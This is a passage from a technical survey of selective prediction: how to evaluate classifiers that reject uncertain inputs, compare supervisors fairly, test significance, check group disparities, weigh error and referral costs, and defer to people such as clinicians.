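Li and colleagues measured this effect. They chose thresholds on validation data in which the unfamiliar inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested them on data in which the unfamiliar inputs were handwritten digits. For comparison, they also searched for the best thresholds on the test data itself. These are the F1 scores on the test data:

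| Thresholds chosen on | Confidence only | Unfamiliarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 0.244 | 0.249 | 0.260 |
| Test data | 0.272 | 0.303 | 0.319 |

DS-F1 would be 0.319, but a team that chose its thresholds beforehand would have achieved 0.260. The best confidence threshold for the test data was 0.371, far below the 0.927 chosen on the validation data. Using both scores still helped when the thresholds were chosen beforehand, but the advantage over the better single score shrank from 1.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

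DS-AURC is optimistic for the same reason, and more so because the pair of thresholds can change at every acceptance rate. It also averages selective risk, so an error that is still accepted at the strictest thresholds affects it disproportionately, as in AURC. A paper that uses these metrics should therefore also report the result for one pair of thresholds chosen on separate data, preferably with a different kind of unfamiliar input.

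## Comparing two supervised models fairly

One supervised model can beat another because its underlying model is right more often, because its supervisor is better at spotting errors, or because its threshold is stricter. A single score combines these effects, so a team that can't separate them doesn't know which part to keep.

Suppose model A is right on 90% of inputs and its supervisor has a failure AUROC of 0.80. Model B is right on only 80%, but its supervisor has a failure AUROC of 0.95. The formula in the previous section gives an AUGRC of 0.023 for A and 0.028 for B, so A wins overall even though B's supervisor ranks predictions much better. The same formula shows what other combinations would score:

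| | Failure AUROC 0.80 | Failure AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 90% | 0.023 (A) | 0.0095 |
| Accuracy 80% | 0.052 | 0.028 (B) |

The best choice may be pairing A's model with B's kind of supervisor, which would miss less than half as many errors as A does now. The team would have to test this, because A's errors may be harder to spot than B's.

The average also hides where each system is better. If the scores of right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width, the selective risks are:

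| Acceptance rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% |

The curves cross at an acceptance rate of about 79%. A team that can send half of its inputs to a fallback should choose B, even though B has the worse AUGRC.

### A procedure for the comparison

1. Test both systems on the same inputs, with the same labels.
2. Report the accuracy of each model without a supervisor.
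3. Match the acceptance rates and compare selective risk, or match selective risk and compare the acceptance rates.
4. Keep the model fixed and swap the supervisors. Then keep the supervisor fixed and swap the models.
5. Plot both risk-coverage curves, and say where they cross and which acceptance rates the fallback can handle.

The models' acceptance rates never match exactly if engineers set the thresholds on separate data, as they should. Rabanser and Papernot give the typical deviation from the target rate as about √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*), where *c* is the acceptance rate and *m* is the number of validation inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 85%, the deviation is 1.1 percentage points. If many predictions share the same score, there may be no threshold that gives the target rate. In that case, Rabanser and Papernot suggest accepting a random subset of the tied predictions.

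Some supervisors are easy to swap. An autoencoder that checks images works the same way with any classifier. The highest softmax value comes from the classifier itself, so engineers have to compute it again for the other model. Ensembles are harder to swap because they change the predictions as well as the score. One solution is to keep a single network's predictions and use the ensemble only to score them. Rabanser describes a score that takes less computation, which compares the predictions of versions of one network saved during training. It doesn't change the network's structure or training, so engineers can compare it with the softmax score on the same model.

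### Equal targets, unequal acceptance

Weiss and Tonella gave all their supervisors the same target false-alarm rate on validation data, but this did not equalise acceptance on the test data. On normal traffic signs with a 10% target, their ensemble reached 97% supervised accuracy at 77% acceptance with vote disagreement as the score, and 99% at 68% acceptance with mean softmax. The ensemble was right on 81% of the images in both cases, so the two results differ only in the score and in how strict the threshold turned out to be. The figures imply that vote disagreement rejected about 8% of the right answers and mean softmax about 17%, although the target was 10% for both.

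To find out which score ranks better, one would loosen the mean-softmax threshold until it also accepted 77% of the images. Mean softmax would rank better if the model got fewer than about 18% of the additional images wrong. The published figures don't include that error rate, and because they are rounded, the break-even point could be anywhere from 10% to 26%.

### The best a supervisor could do

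As we saw in the first section, even a perfect supervisor can't raise supervised accuracy above min(1, *a*/*c*), where *a* is the model's accuracy and *c* the acceptance rate. The gap between this perfect-ordering bound and a system's supervised accuracy is the selective risk that a better supervisor could remove.

At 90% acceptance, model B's accuracy can't exceed 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 88.9%. It reaches 88.2%, so a perfect supervisor would add less than a point. Model A reaches 93.1% and could reach 100%, so a perfect supervisor would add 6.9 points. A is still clearly the better system at this acceptance rate. The distance to the bound can help a team decide whether to work on the supervisor, but it is a poor way to choose between systems.

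### Where the gap comes from

The distance to the bound is called the selective classification gap. Rabanser and Papernot show that it is at most the sum of the five terms from the first section: noise in the answers, model weakness, ranking error, chance variation and a remainder. The noise term is the average chance that even the best possible rule would be wrong on an accepted input. Model weakness is the accuracy lost on accepted inputs because the model falls short of that rule. Chance variation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test inputs.

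The printed formula for model weakness is wrong. It compares the chance that the model is right with the chance that the true answer is class 1, which are equal whenever the model predicts class 1. Suppose a model always predicts class 1, but only 30% of answers are class 1 and the inputs give no information about which ones. At 30% acceptance, the model's gap is 70 points, but the noise term is 30 points and the model-weakness and ranking terms are zero. Measuring the loss relative to the best possible rule, as described above, fixes the bound.

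Even then, the terms don't divide the gap into separate shares. In the running example, the gap is 3.5 points, but if the answers contain no noise, the terms add up to 7. The 30 accepted errors count once as model weakness, because a better model would have got them right, and again as ranking error, because a better supervisor would have rejected them. The bound still holds, but the team can't use it to work out whether the model or the supervisor is at fault. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, and that using a larger model often improves the ranking too.

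#### Experiments on the separate sources

Their main experiments vary everything except the size of the test set:

| Source | What they varied | Result | Remedies they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The overlap of two crescents of points; photographs on which human labellers disagreed | More noise, larger gap | Several labels for each input |
| Model weakness | Simple and flexible classifiers on the crescents; three networks of different sizes on photographs | Weaker model, larger gap | A larger model, or training that imitates one |
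| Ranking | Four ways to obtain confidence scores | Ensembles reduced the gap most | Ensembles, or a score that uses internal features |
| Changed data | Sheared, rotated and shifted points; corrupted photographs; tissue images from another hospital | Larger change, larger gap | Detecting the change and adapting the model |

The ranking experiment compared the highest softmax value, the same value after temperature scaling, Self-Adaptive Training and an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Self-Adaptive Training reduced the gap slightly.

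The evidence on model size is less clear than it looks. They average the gap over all acceptance rates, which gives excess AURC, and that measure partly depends on accuracy. Their small test on language models shows the problem. They gave two sizes of Gemma 3, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The last two rows follow from the published figures:

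| | ARC, 4B | ARC, 12B | MMLU, 4B | MMLU, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.2% | 68.9% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Excess AURC | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.082 |
| Excess AURC expected from random scores | 0.324 | 0.257 | 0.308 | 0.219 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Rabanser and Papernot correctly conclude that the larger model has the smaller gap. But after adjusting for accuracy, the larger model ranks its answers no better than the smaller one, and slightly worse on MMLU, so it does not provide a better supervisor.

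The 4B model also had an excess AURC of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Random scores have an average excess AURC of no more than 0.368 at any accuracy, so the model's ranking of the noisiest questions was at most slightly better than chance.

#### Why rescaling the score cannot help

A monotone rescaling keeps the order of the scores, so at a given acceptance rate the supervisor's decisions and the gap stay the same. Some calibration methods sort scores into a few bins and give every prediction in a bin the same value. This can make the supervisor's decisions worse, because the scores no longer rank predictions within a bin.

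Temperature scaling can change the order, as it did with images A and B earlier, because it works on the raw numbers before softmax combines them. Let *z*<sub>top</sub> be the highest raw number and *z*<sub>*j*</sub> the number for another class *j*. At temperature *T*, the highest softmax value is

1 ÷ (1 + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>(*z*<sub>*j*</sub> − *z*<sub>top</sub>)/*T*</sup>).

With two classes, the sum has one term, so a larger lead always means a higher score. With three or more, the score depends on how several leads add up, and temperature changes the balance between them. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes:

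| Raw numbers | Score at *T* = 1 | Score at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

For the first input, two classes score moderately close to the top class. For the second, one class scores very close to the top and another scores far below it. Raising the temperature increases the probability of the lowest-scoring class in the second input most in proportional terms, but the two moderate classes in the first input gain more combined, so the order of the two inputs reverses.

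Such reversals can occur even when the two scores are not equal. In the example, the scores are equal at a temperature of about 1.72, but the reversal also occurs at 2, 3 and other higher temperatures. How often it happens therefore depends on the data and the temperature chosen. Their argument that reversals are extremely rare understates how often they can happen, because it counts only the isolated temperatures at which the scores are equal. Their experiments are better evidence, and they showed only a small effect on the gap.

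#### A test for unused information

They also trained a small network on held-out data to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's confidence does, it may be possible to rank the predictions better without changing the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the extra network could add little to the scores of any of the four methods. On CIFAR-100, it could improve the ordinary softmax score considerably, with or without temperature scaling, but could add little to Self-Adaptive Training or the ensemble. On photographs of car models, it could improve every method's score except the ensemble's, where there was little to gain. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a score is practically optimal when the extra network finds no improvement. That conclusion is too strong, because another network, or one with access to the original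 image, might still find one. The test is more useful when the network clearly improves a score, because this shows the team that its current score ignores available information.

### Did learned rejection work?

A comparison of models trained to reject can easily credit the wrong part of a model for its performance. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes the two best-known designs. SelectiveNet has three outputs on top of a shared network. One makes the prediction, one gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the third learns the same task from all training examples so that the network doesn't focus too much on the easy ones. Deep Gamblers adds a class for abstaining.

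The original paper, *SelectiveNet* (2019), claimed the most accurate classification at a given rejection rate. It attributed this to training both parts of the model together, which makes the model focus on inputs it won't reject. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) reported selective error rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier methods.

In 2022, Feng and colleagues argued in *Towards Better Selective Classification* that the gains credited to learned rejection came from a better classifier. The 2020 results on CIFAR-10 already pointed that way. Converted into errors per 10,000 images, they are:

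| | Errors, nothing rejected | Missed errors, 10% rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Adaptive Training | 605 | 174 | 431 |
| Deep Gamblers | 612 | 197 | 415 |
| SelectiveNet | 679 | 219 | 460 |
| Ordinary network, highest softmax | 679 | 260 | 419 |

With 10% of images rejected, Deep Gamblers missed 63 fewer errors than the ordinary network. But it had made 67 fewer errors before any rejection, and its supervisor caught 4 fewer. Self-Adaptive Training missed 86 fewer errors than the ordinary network, but had made 74 fewer before any rejection. Both methods caught a larger share of their own errors than the ordinary network did (68% and 71%, compared with 62%), so these counts don't rule out some improvement in ranking.

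The error rate reported for SelectiveNet with nothing rejected is probably the ordinary network's result, because the two are identical, including the variation between runs. If so, we can't tell from it how accurate SelectiveNet's own classifier was, or whether SelectiveNet is the exception it appears to be in catching more errors from the same starting point.

Engineers can test whether a learned reject option helps by replacing it with another supervisor. They train a network with the reject option, then ignore that option and rank the same predictions by highest softmax value. If this ranking works as well as the learned rejection, the training improved the classifier and the learned rejection added nothing.

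In later tests, learned rejection played a modest role at most. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, Self-Adaptive Training reduced the gap slightly, and less than an ensemble did. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Traub and colleagues described earlier, Deep Gamblers beat dropout on both accuracy and ranking. Neither comparison held the model fixed, so a better classifier could explain part of both results.

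### Could the difference be chance?

Two systems tested on the same inputs tend to fail on many of the same ones, and a good comparison takes this overlap into account. Suppose two supervisors for one model each accept 850 of 1,000 inputs. The first misses 30 errors and the second misses 40, and 25 of those errors are the same. The evidence for a difference comes from the errors that only one supervisor misses, 5 for the first and 15 for the second. The second supervisor misses 10 more errors than the first, with a 95% range of about 1 to 19. If the supervisors had been tested on separate sets of inputs, the range would have been about −6 to 26, which is too wide to show which was better.

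The paired bootstrap does this for any measure, including AUGRC:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random from the 1,000 test inputs, with repetition.
2. Calculate the measure for both systems on the drawn inputs, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If it excludes zero, chance in the choice of test inputs is an unlikely explanation.

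#### Many comparisons

Thirteen confidence scores form 78 pairs. If all the scores were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about four false discoveries on average. Holm's correction guards against this by comparing the smallest *p*-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) with 0.05/78, the next with 0.05/77, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold.

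Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on 500 bootstrap samples, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with Holm's correction. The correction is suitable, but the test is less so, because it counts the 500 samples as independent evidence although they all come from one test set. A score that wins in only 60% of the samples can therefore pass as significantly better, even after the correction, and with more samples, even smaller leads could pass. The results show which order is most common under resampling, but they are weaker evidence that one score is better than another. Traub and colleagues also warn against choosing a single best score from the ranks alone, because a score can rank below its neighbour overall and still beat it in most samples.

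#### Variation between training runs

A bootstrap over test inputs tests whether one trained network is better than another. Showing that one training method is better requires several runs of each method, because training the same network again from a different random start gives different errors, and the bootstrap doesn't measure that variation.

The CIFAR-10 results above come from three runs. With 5% of images rejected, Self-Adaptive Training had a selective risk of 3.37% (standard deviation between runs: 0.05 points), and Deep Gamblers had 3.49% (0.15 points). The difference of 0.12 points is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so three runs can't establish which is better. The Self-Adaptive Training paper also copied the other methods' results from earlier publications. It used the same experimental settings, but comparing the methods image by image would require their individual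 predictions.

#### Why errors matter more than inputs

A large test set can still provide little evidence if it contains few errors. With 30 missed errors, the true rate could plausibly be a third lower or about 40% higher than the measured one, whether the supervisor accepted 850 inputs or 85,000. Thirty missed errors among 85,000 accepted inputs is a much lower rate than 30 among 850, but the larger test is no better for detecting whether one supervisor misses, say, 20% fewer errors than another.

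The number of wrong predictions also limits how precisely failure AUROC can be estimated, because the metric compares right predictions with wrong ones. With 100 wrong predictions, adding more right ones soon stops making the estimate much more precise. More accurate models therefore need larger test sets, and papers should report the number of errors next to the number of inputs.

General guarantees give even wider margins. In Rabanser and Papernot's proof, the margin for each average is √(ln(6/*δ*)/(2*n*)). With 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.5-point gap in the running example. A bootstrap gives a narrower range because it uses the observed errors.

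### Results for separate groups

One system can be more accurate than another overall but less accurate for some groups. Jones and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that rejecting uncertain predictions can widen existing accuracy differences between groups, even as average accuracy improves. They call this failure insidious because the system appears to work well unless someone checks each group.

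A confidence threshold can affect groups differently because their margins differ. A prediction's margin is its confidence, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The threshold removes predictions with margins close to zero, whether they are right or wrong. If the model is mostly right on a group, nearly all the remaining predictions are right, but if it is often confidently wrong, the threshold can remove more right answers than errors.

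Suppose 95% of inputs come from a group on which the model is right 95% of the time, and the other 5% from a group on which it is right only 40% of the time. This can happen if the model has learned a shortcut that fails for the smaller group, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. If the margins in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold one standard deviation from zero gives:

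| | Accuracy without a supervisor | Supervised accuracy | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 95% | 99% | 74% |
| Smaller group | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| All inputs | 92% | 98% | 72% |

The gap between the groups grows from 55 to 68 points, while the overall result looks excellent. The outcome depends on the model's initial accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a smaller group with 60% accuracy would have improved to 68%.

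#### Remedies and what they cost

Jones and colleagues found that rejection can still work well when the model is equally accurate for every group before it rejects anything. They trained such models with group distributionally robust optimisation, according to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023). This method concentrates on the group with the largest loss, and it requires someone to define the groups and label the training examples by group. Jones and colleagues describe training with less of this information as an open problem.

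Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the example, a looser threshold could raise the smaller group's acceptance rate from 33% to about 75%, in line with the larger group. But its supervised accuracy would rise to only 37%, and missed errors would rise from 23% to 47% of its inputs. Most of the additional answers would be wrong, so equal acceptance would be of little benefit to the group.

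O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, point out that confidence thresholds reject predictions for small groups most often, because little data means low confidence. In Adult, a standard dataset, they grouped together people whose recorded characteristics were all identical. Groups of 25 or fewer contained 37% of the non-white people, compared with 9% of the white people.

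For each group of identical people, the classifier tests whether "yes for everyone" or "no for everyone" is compatible with the data. It abstains only if the data rule out both, rather than using a confidence threshold. For example, if exactly 50 of 100 identical people repaid a loan, either answer would be wrong for half of them, so the classifier abstains. If a group has only three people, the data rule out very little, so the classifier relies on the broader groups they belong to.

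That avoids rejecting people just because they are rare. But a small group may differ from the broader ones, and its members then receive a wrong answer where a confidence threshold might have sent them to a person. The method is also designed for data sorted into categories. O'Neill and Costello report that their classifier was more accurate than the standard ones on all three of their datasets, counting only the groups for which it makes a prediction. The comparison is fair only if the standard classifiers answer for the same people or reject the same share.

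#### Small groups and noisy results

Splitting the results by group also makes each estimate less certain. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that fixed limits on the difference between groups often raise false alarms for small groups and miss real differences between large ones. The thesis proposes a test that adapts to group size and reports the smallest difference it could have detected.

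Rejection makes this problem worse because it shrinks the groups further. If a supervisor accepts 33% of a group with 150 test inputs, only about 50 remain. At a supervised accuracy of around 95%, a test on 50 inputs could reliably detect a difference from a much larger group only if the difference were at least roughly 9 percentage points. With 5,000 accepted inputs, it could detect a difference of about 1 point. A finding of "no significant difference" for the smaller group would be weak evidence that the supervisor treats that group fairly. The team should collect more test inputs from that group, or at least publish the smallest difference the test could have detected.

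## Counting the cost of errors, rejections and the fallback

Selective risk and AUGRC measure the errors a supervisor accepts, but not the cost of handling the inputs it rejects. Those inputs go to a person, another model or a safe default, and this fallback takes time or money and can also go wrong. Once a team expresses all these costs in the same unit, it can work out whether a supervisor is worth having and which of two is better.

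### The cost formula

Let *L* be the average loss from an undetected error and *r* the cost of handling one rejected input. Then

expected cost = (missed errors + fallback errors) × *L* + rejections × *r*.

In the running example, the model gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and the supervisor rejects 70 of those errors and 80 right answers. Without the supervisor, the total cost is 100*L*. With the supervisor and a fallback that is always right, it is 30*L* + 150*r*. The supervisor lowers the total cost when 70*L* exceeds 150*r*, so *r* has to be below about 0.47*L*. The factor 0.47 is the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, 70 out of 150.

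Suppose the fallback errs on 10% of the rejected inputs. That adds 15 errors, so the cost becomes 45*L* + 150*r* and the limit falls to 0.37*L*. In general, the limit is *L* times the amount by which the model's error rate on the rejected inputs exceeds the fallback's. If the fallback does worse than the model on those inputs, the supervisor adds errors and isn't worth having even if *r* is zero.

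The ratio of *r* to *L* can also determine which of two supervisors costs less. Supervisor A is the one in the running example, and B is a stricter one that misses only 10 errors but rejects 300 inputs. The table gives the total cost in multiples of *L*, which is always 100 without a supervisor.

| *r* ÷ *L* | A, perfect fallback | B, perfect fallback | A, fallback errs on 10% | B, fallback errs on 10% |
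|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 33 | 16 | 48 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 100 | 90 | 130 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 190 | 135 | 220 |

B is better if *r* is below 0.13*L* with a perfect fallback, but only if *r* is below 0.03*L* with the fallback that errs. The second limit is a little too low, because the extra 150 inputs B rejects are fairly easy (the model was right on 130 of them). If the fallback errs on only 5% of those 150, the limit is 0.08*L*.

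A team rarely knows *L* exactly, but if the fallback is perfect, the team can choose B over A as long as it agrees that an undetected error is more than 7.5 times as bad as a rejection.

### Errors that differ in harm

The formula uses one average loss, but a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title. When losses vary this much, a metric that records only right or wrong can't rank systems by loss.

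The ten predictions used earlier to draw the risk-coverage curve have errors in third, eighth and tenth place. In one system, the third prediction's error could cost 1 and the eighth's 20, while in a second system these costs are swapped. Both systems have an AURC of 0.187, an AUGRC of 0.12 and a failure AUROC of 0.71. But if the supervisor accepts the first seven predictions, the third is the only error accepted, so the first system loses 1 and the second loses 20.

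Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that AURC depends only on the order of right and wrong predictions. Swapping an error that causes a small loss with one that causes a large loss therefore leaves it unchanged. They also prove that AURC can rank the system with the larger loss higher. Suppose S and T each make one error in ten predictions. S's error is in eighth place and causes a loss of 20, while T's is in third place and causes a loss of 1. S has the better AURC, 0.034 compared with 0.143. S also loses less if the supervisor accepts three to seven predictions, but if it accepts eight or more, S loses 20 and T loses 1.

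Their own measure, UtilityAUC, gives each response a value: 1 for a right answer, −*L* for a wrong one, −*C* for refusing a question that has an answer, and 1 for refusing a question that has none. The calculation keeps the *k* highest-scoring responses, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the values. It then averages these results over all *k* and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. With ten predictions, third place has three times the weight of eighth place, so T beats S whenever the penalty for the more serious error is above 5.

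Different losses also call for different thresholds. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average and refusing is worth −*C*. Answering is therefore the better choice when

*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*) ÷ (1 + *L*).

This is Chow's rule with a separate error cost for each question. With *C* = 2, the model answers a question whose error costs 14.6 only if the answer has at least an 81% probability of being correct. For a question whose error costs 105, the threshold is 97%.

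AUGRC can also use such costs, but Lei and colleagues point out that someone still has to supply them. They also point out that rejected inputs add nothing to AUGRC. A needless rejection therefore counts the same as a justified one.

### Measuring the cost of language models' errors

UtilityBench contains 15,000 questions. Half come from 17 existing datasets and have answers. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, for example because essential information is missing.

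To estimate the harm of a wrong answer, Lei and colleagues showed language models four questions at a time and asked which wrong answer would do the most harm and which the least. A statistical model turned these choices into a cost for each question, from 0.07 to 105, with a median of 2. For 1,500 of the questions, the ranking by cost had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking based on the judgements of 25 master's and doctoral students. The costs therefore measure how harmful an error seems, which may differ from the harm it would do.

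The scale also depends on a choice of unit. They set the median at 2 partly because psychologists have found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. They also set the penalty for a needless refusal at 2. With these values, a model should guess on any answerable question where the penalty for an error is 2 or less, however unlikely its guess is to be right.

They tested 20 language models. Three of them had almost the same accuracy on answerable questions but different UtilityAUC. The two columns of wrong answers follow from the published rates:

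| | Right answers, answerable questions | Wrong answers, answerable questions | Answers to unanswerable questions | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61% | 13% | 10% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61% | 22% | 12% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% | 21% | 18% | 0.748 |

Lei and colleagues treat this as support for their proof that models with equal accuracy can have different costs. But the three models also made different numbers of errors, and counting those errors would have ranked the models in the same order as their costs. Accuracy didn't show the difference because it counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

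Their comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash is better evidence that harm matters. Sol was right on 75% of answerable questions and Gemini on 62%, but Sol also answered 38% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 8% for Gemini. Sol's additional right answers made up for its additional errors in subjects where errors do little harm, but Gemini's caution was worth more where they do more harm. Overall, Gemini had the highest UtilityAUC of all 20 models, at 0.823, compared with 0.730 for Sol.

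More reasoning didn't reliably help either. With its reasoning mode on, MiMo V2.5 correctly answered 74% of answerable questions, up from 60%. But it also answered many more unanswerable ones, and its UtilityAUC fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

The rankings depend on the penalty for a refusal, as does the choice between A and B. They changed little for penalties between 0.5 and 4, clearly from 8 upwards, and substantially from 16. Gemini 3.5 Flash was near the top when refusals carried no penalty and fell as the penalty grew, while Sol rose. The rankings also favour cautious models because half the questions are unanswerable, so they might differ for a service that receives few such questions.

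Lei and colleagues interpret the penalty for a needless refusal as the result of limited capacity. They prove that if a support team can take only a fixed number of needless refusals, the best policy is the same as if each one carried a fixed penalty, equal to the benefit of having room for one more. A team that can't put a price on its reviewers' time can therefore start from the number of cases they can handle.

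The main comparison doesn't test how well confidence scores rank answers, because it gave every answer a score of 1 and every refusal a score of 0. AURC wasn't calculated for the 20 models either. The conflict between AURC and cost has therefore been shown only mathematically, and we don't yet know how often it changes a ranking in practice. In a smaller test with five models, using the models' own stated confidence as the score raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07.

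### Learning to defer

When the fallback is a person, a confidence threshold can send them the wrong cases. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on case X and a doctor has a 60% chance. On case Y, the model has a 90% chance and the doctor 99%. A threshold of 80% sends X to the doctor and leaves Y to the model, which is the worse choice in both cases.

Learning to defer compares the two. Let *p*<sub>model</sub> and *p*<sub>person</sub> be their chances of being right on a case. Keeping the case costs (1 − *p*<sub>model</sub>)*L* on average, and deferring it costs *r* + (1 − *p*<sub>person</sub>)*L*. The system should defer when

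(*p*<sub>person</sub> − *p*<sub>model</sub>) × *L* > *r*.

The hard part is estimating *p*<sub>person</sub> before the person has seen the case, which requires past cases that record both the person's answer and the right answer.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a simple deferral system for wildlife cameras, which take many pictures with no animal in them. Their model scored each picture from 0 to 1 for containing an animal, and the system deferred to volunteers every picture whose score fell between two thresholds. The researchers searched a grid of threshold pairs for the one that made the model and volunteers most accurate together, while limiting the share of pictures deferred. A single volunteer was right on 96.1% of pictures and the model on 97.2%. Always choosing whichever of the two was right on each picture would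 have given 99.4%.

On a test set of about 150,000 pictures, the system deferred 1,297. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures the system kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Deferral therefore removed about 550 of the model's roughly 3,800 errors, or one in seven.

They estimate that people would spend at most 3 hours a month on the deferred pictures, compared with 302 hours on all of them. The 302 hours assume 10 seconds for every picture, but they also say that an easy one takes about a second. If the easy pictures took a second each and the deferred ones still took 10, looking at everything would take about 33 hours a month, so looking at only the deferred pictures would still save about 30 hours.

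### What people do with rejected cases

Rejected cases are harder than average for people as well as for models. Bondi and colleagues showed 80 deferred pictures to each of 198 people recruited online. The model was right on half of these pictures. People were right on about 66% of the pictures the model had classified correctly and about 51% of the others. At those rates, people would be right on about 60% of the full mix of pictures the system deferred, only 2 points better than the model. Deferring would then be worthwhile only if *r* were below about 0.02*L*. Experienced volunteers might do better, but using their average accuracy of 96.1% for these pictures would be far too optimistic.

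The experiment also tested what to tell people. Each participant saw some pictures with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both. The two figures marked "about" follow from the published averages:

| | Not told of the deferral | Told of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

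People were more accurate when they were told that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that participants expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder. Showing people the model's prediction made them less accurate, mainly when the prediction was wrong. On those pictures, people who saw only the prediction were right 42% of the time, worse than guessing.

A study of clinicians had a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using written cases based on real patients. There were three possible causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease), and a patient could have any combination of them. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. At random,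 125 clinicians saw every prediction, and 134 used a system that withheld all the wrong ones and a few right ones. For each withheld prediction, they saw a message that the model deferred to them. These are the results for the conditions where the system would withhold its prediction:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
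| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still omitted more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. This couldn't have happened with the camera pictures, because each picture came with only one question.

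Among clinicians who had used AI tools before, the rate of omitted treatments was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among the rest. The study was too small to test this difference. Experienced users were also more often physicians, so their training may explain part of the difference.

The order of the cases weakens the main finding. Everyone worked without AI first, so tiredness or haste might have increased omissions in the later cases, which were treated with AI. Omissions were about equally common in both AI groups, as one would expect from an order effect. The randomized comparison is between the two AI groups, where the clear benefit of withholding was fewer unneeded treatments.

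Evaluations of referral usually assume that people handle a rejected case as they would without AI. Here that would mean an accuracy of 62%, but the measured accuracy was 55%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The two error rates in the last column would imply an accuracy of 58% or 59% if they came from the same calculation, but each comes from a separate statistical model. The type of error changed more clearly than the total error rate. Jabbour and colleagues consider a missed treatment potentially more harmful than an unneeded one, so an evaluation should give the two errors separate losses.

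Neither experiment can show how people perform at the end of a long shift, since the sessions took only 20 to 30 minutes. Reviewers who get one difficult case after another may tire, so a stricter threshold could raise the fallback's error rate as well as the number of rejections.

### Simulated referral in medicine

Most medical studies of referral, including Albzour and Lam's cervical-cell study, use recorded cases and assume what the doctor would have done. With their pair of networks, a supervisor could accept 72.8% of the 917 cells without an error. It would refer the other cells, about 250, of which the networks had misclassified 25. If the reader is always right, referring these cells is worthwhile when a referral costs less than a tenth as much as an error.

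No human reader took part, however, and finding the threshold that excludes every error requires the correct labels. The referral rate could also be very different in a clinic, because nearly three quarters of the cells in this dataset are abnormal, whereas most slides in a screening programme are normal.

The study also shows why the type of error matters. If the system has to classify every cell, the pair misses four more abnormal cells than the single network but wrongly flags about ten fewer normal ones. The pair is then better only if missing an abnormal cell is less than 2.5 times as bad as flagging a normal one, which seems unlikely in cancer screening. With referral, the pair could still be better, because its errors are mostly among its least confident predictions.

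In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) built a network that outlines a brain tumour on an MRI scan and predicts its grade and two genetic features that influence treatment. They trained it on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236 others from public collections. Uncertainty scores helped to detect errors in every task, but no method of computing them (dropout, ensembles or the two combined) was consistently best. A trust score that combined uncertainty about the outline with uncertainty about the diagnosis didn't consistently beat uncertainty about the diagnosis alone, so a simpler supervisor would do about as well.

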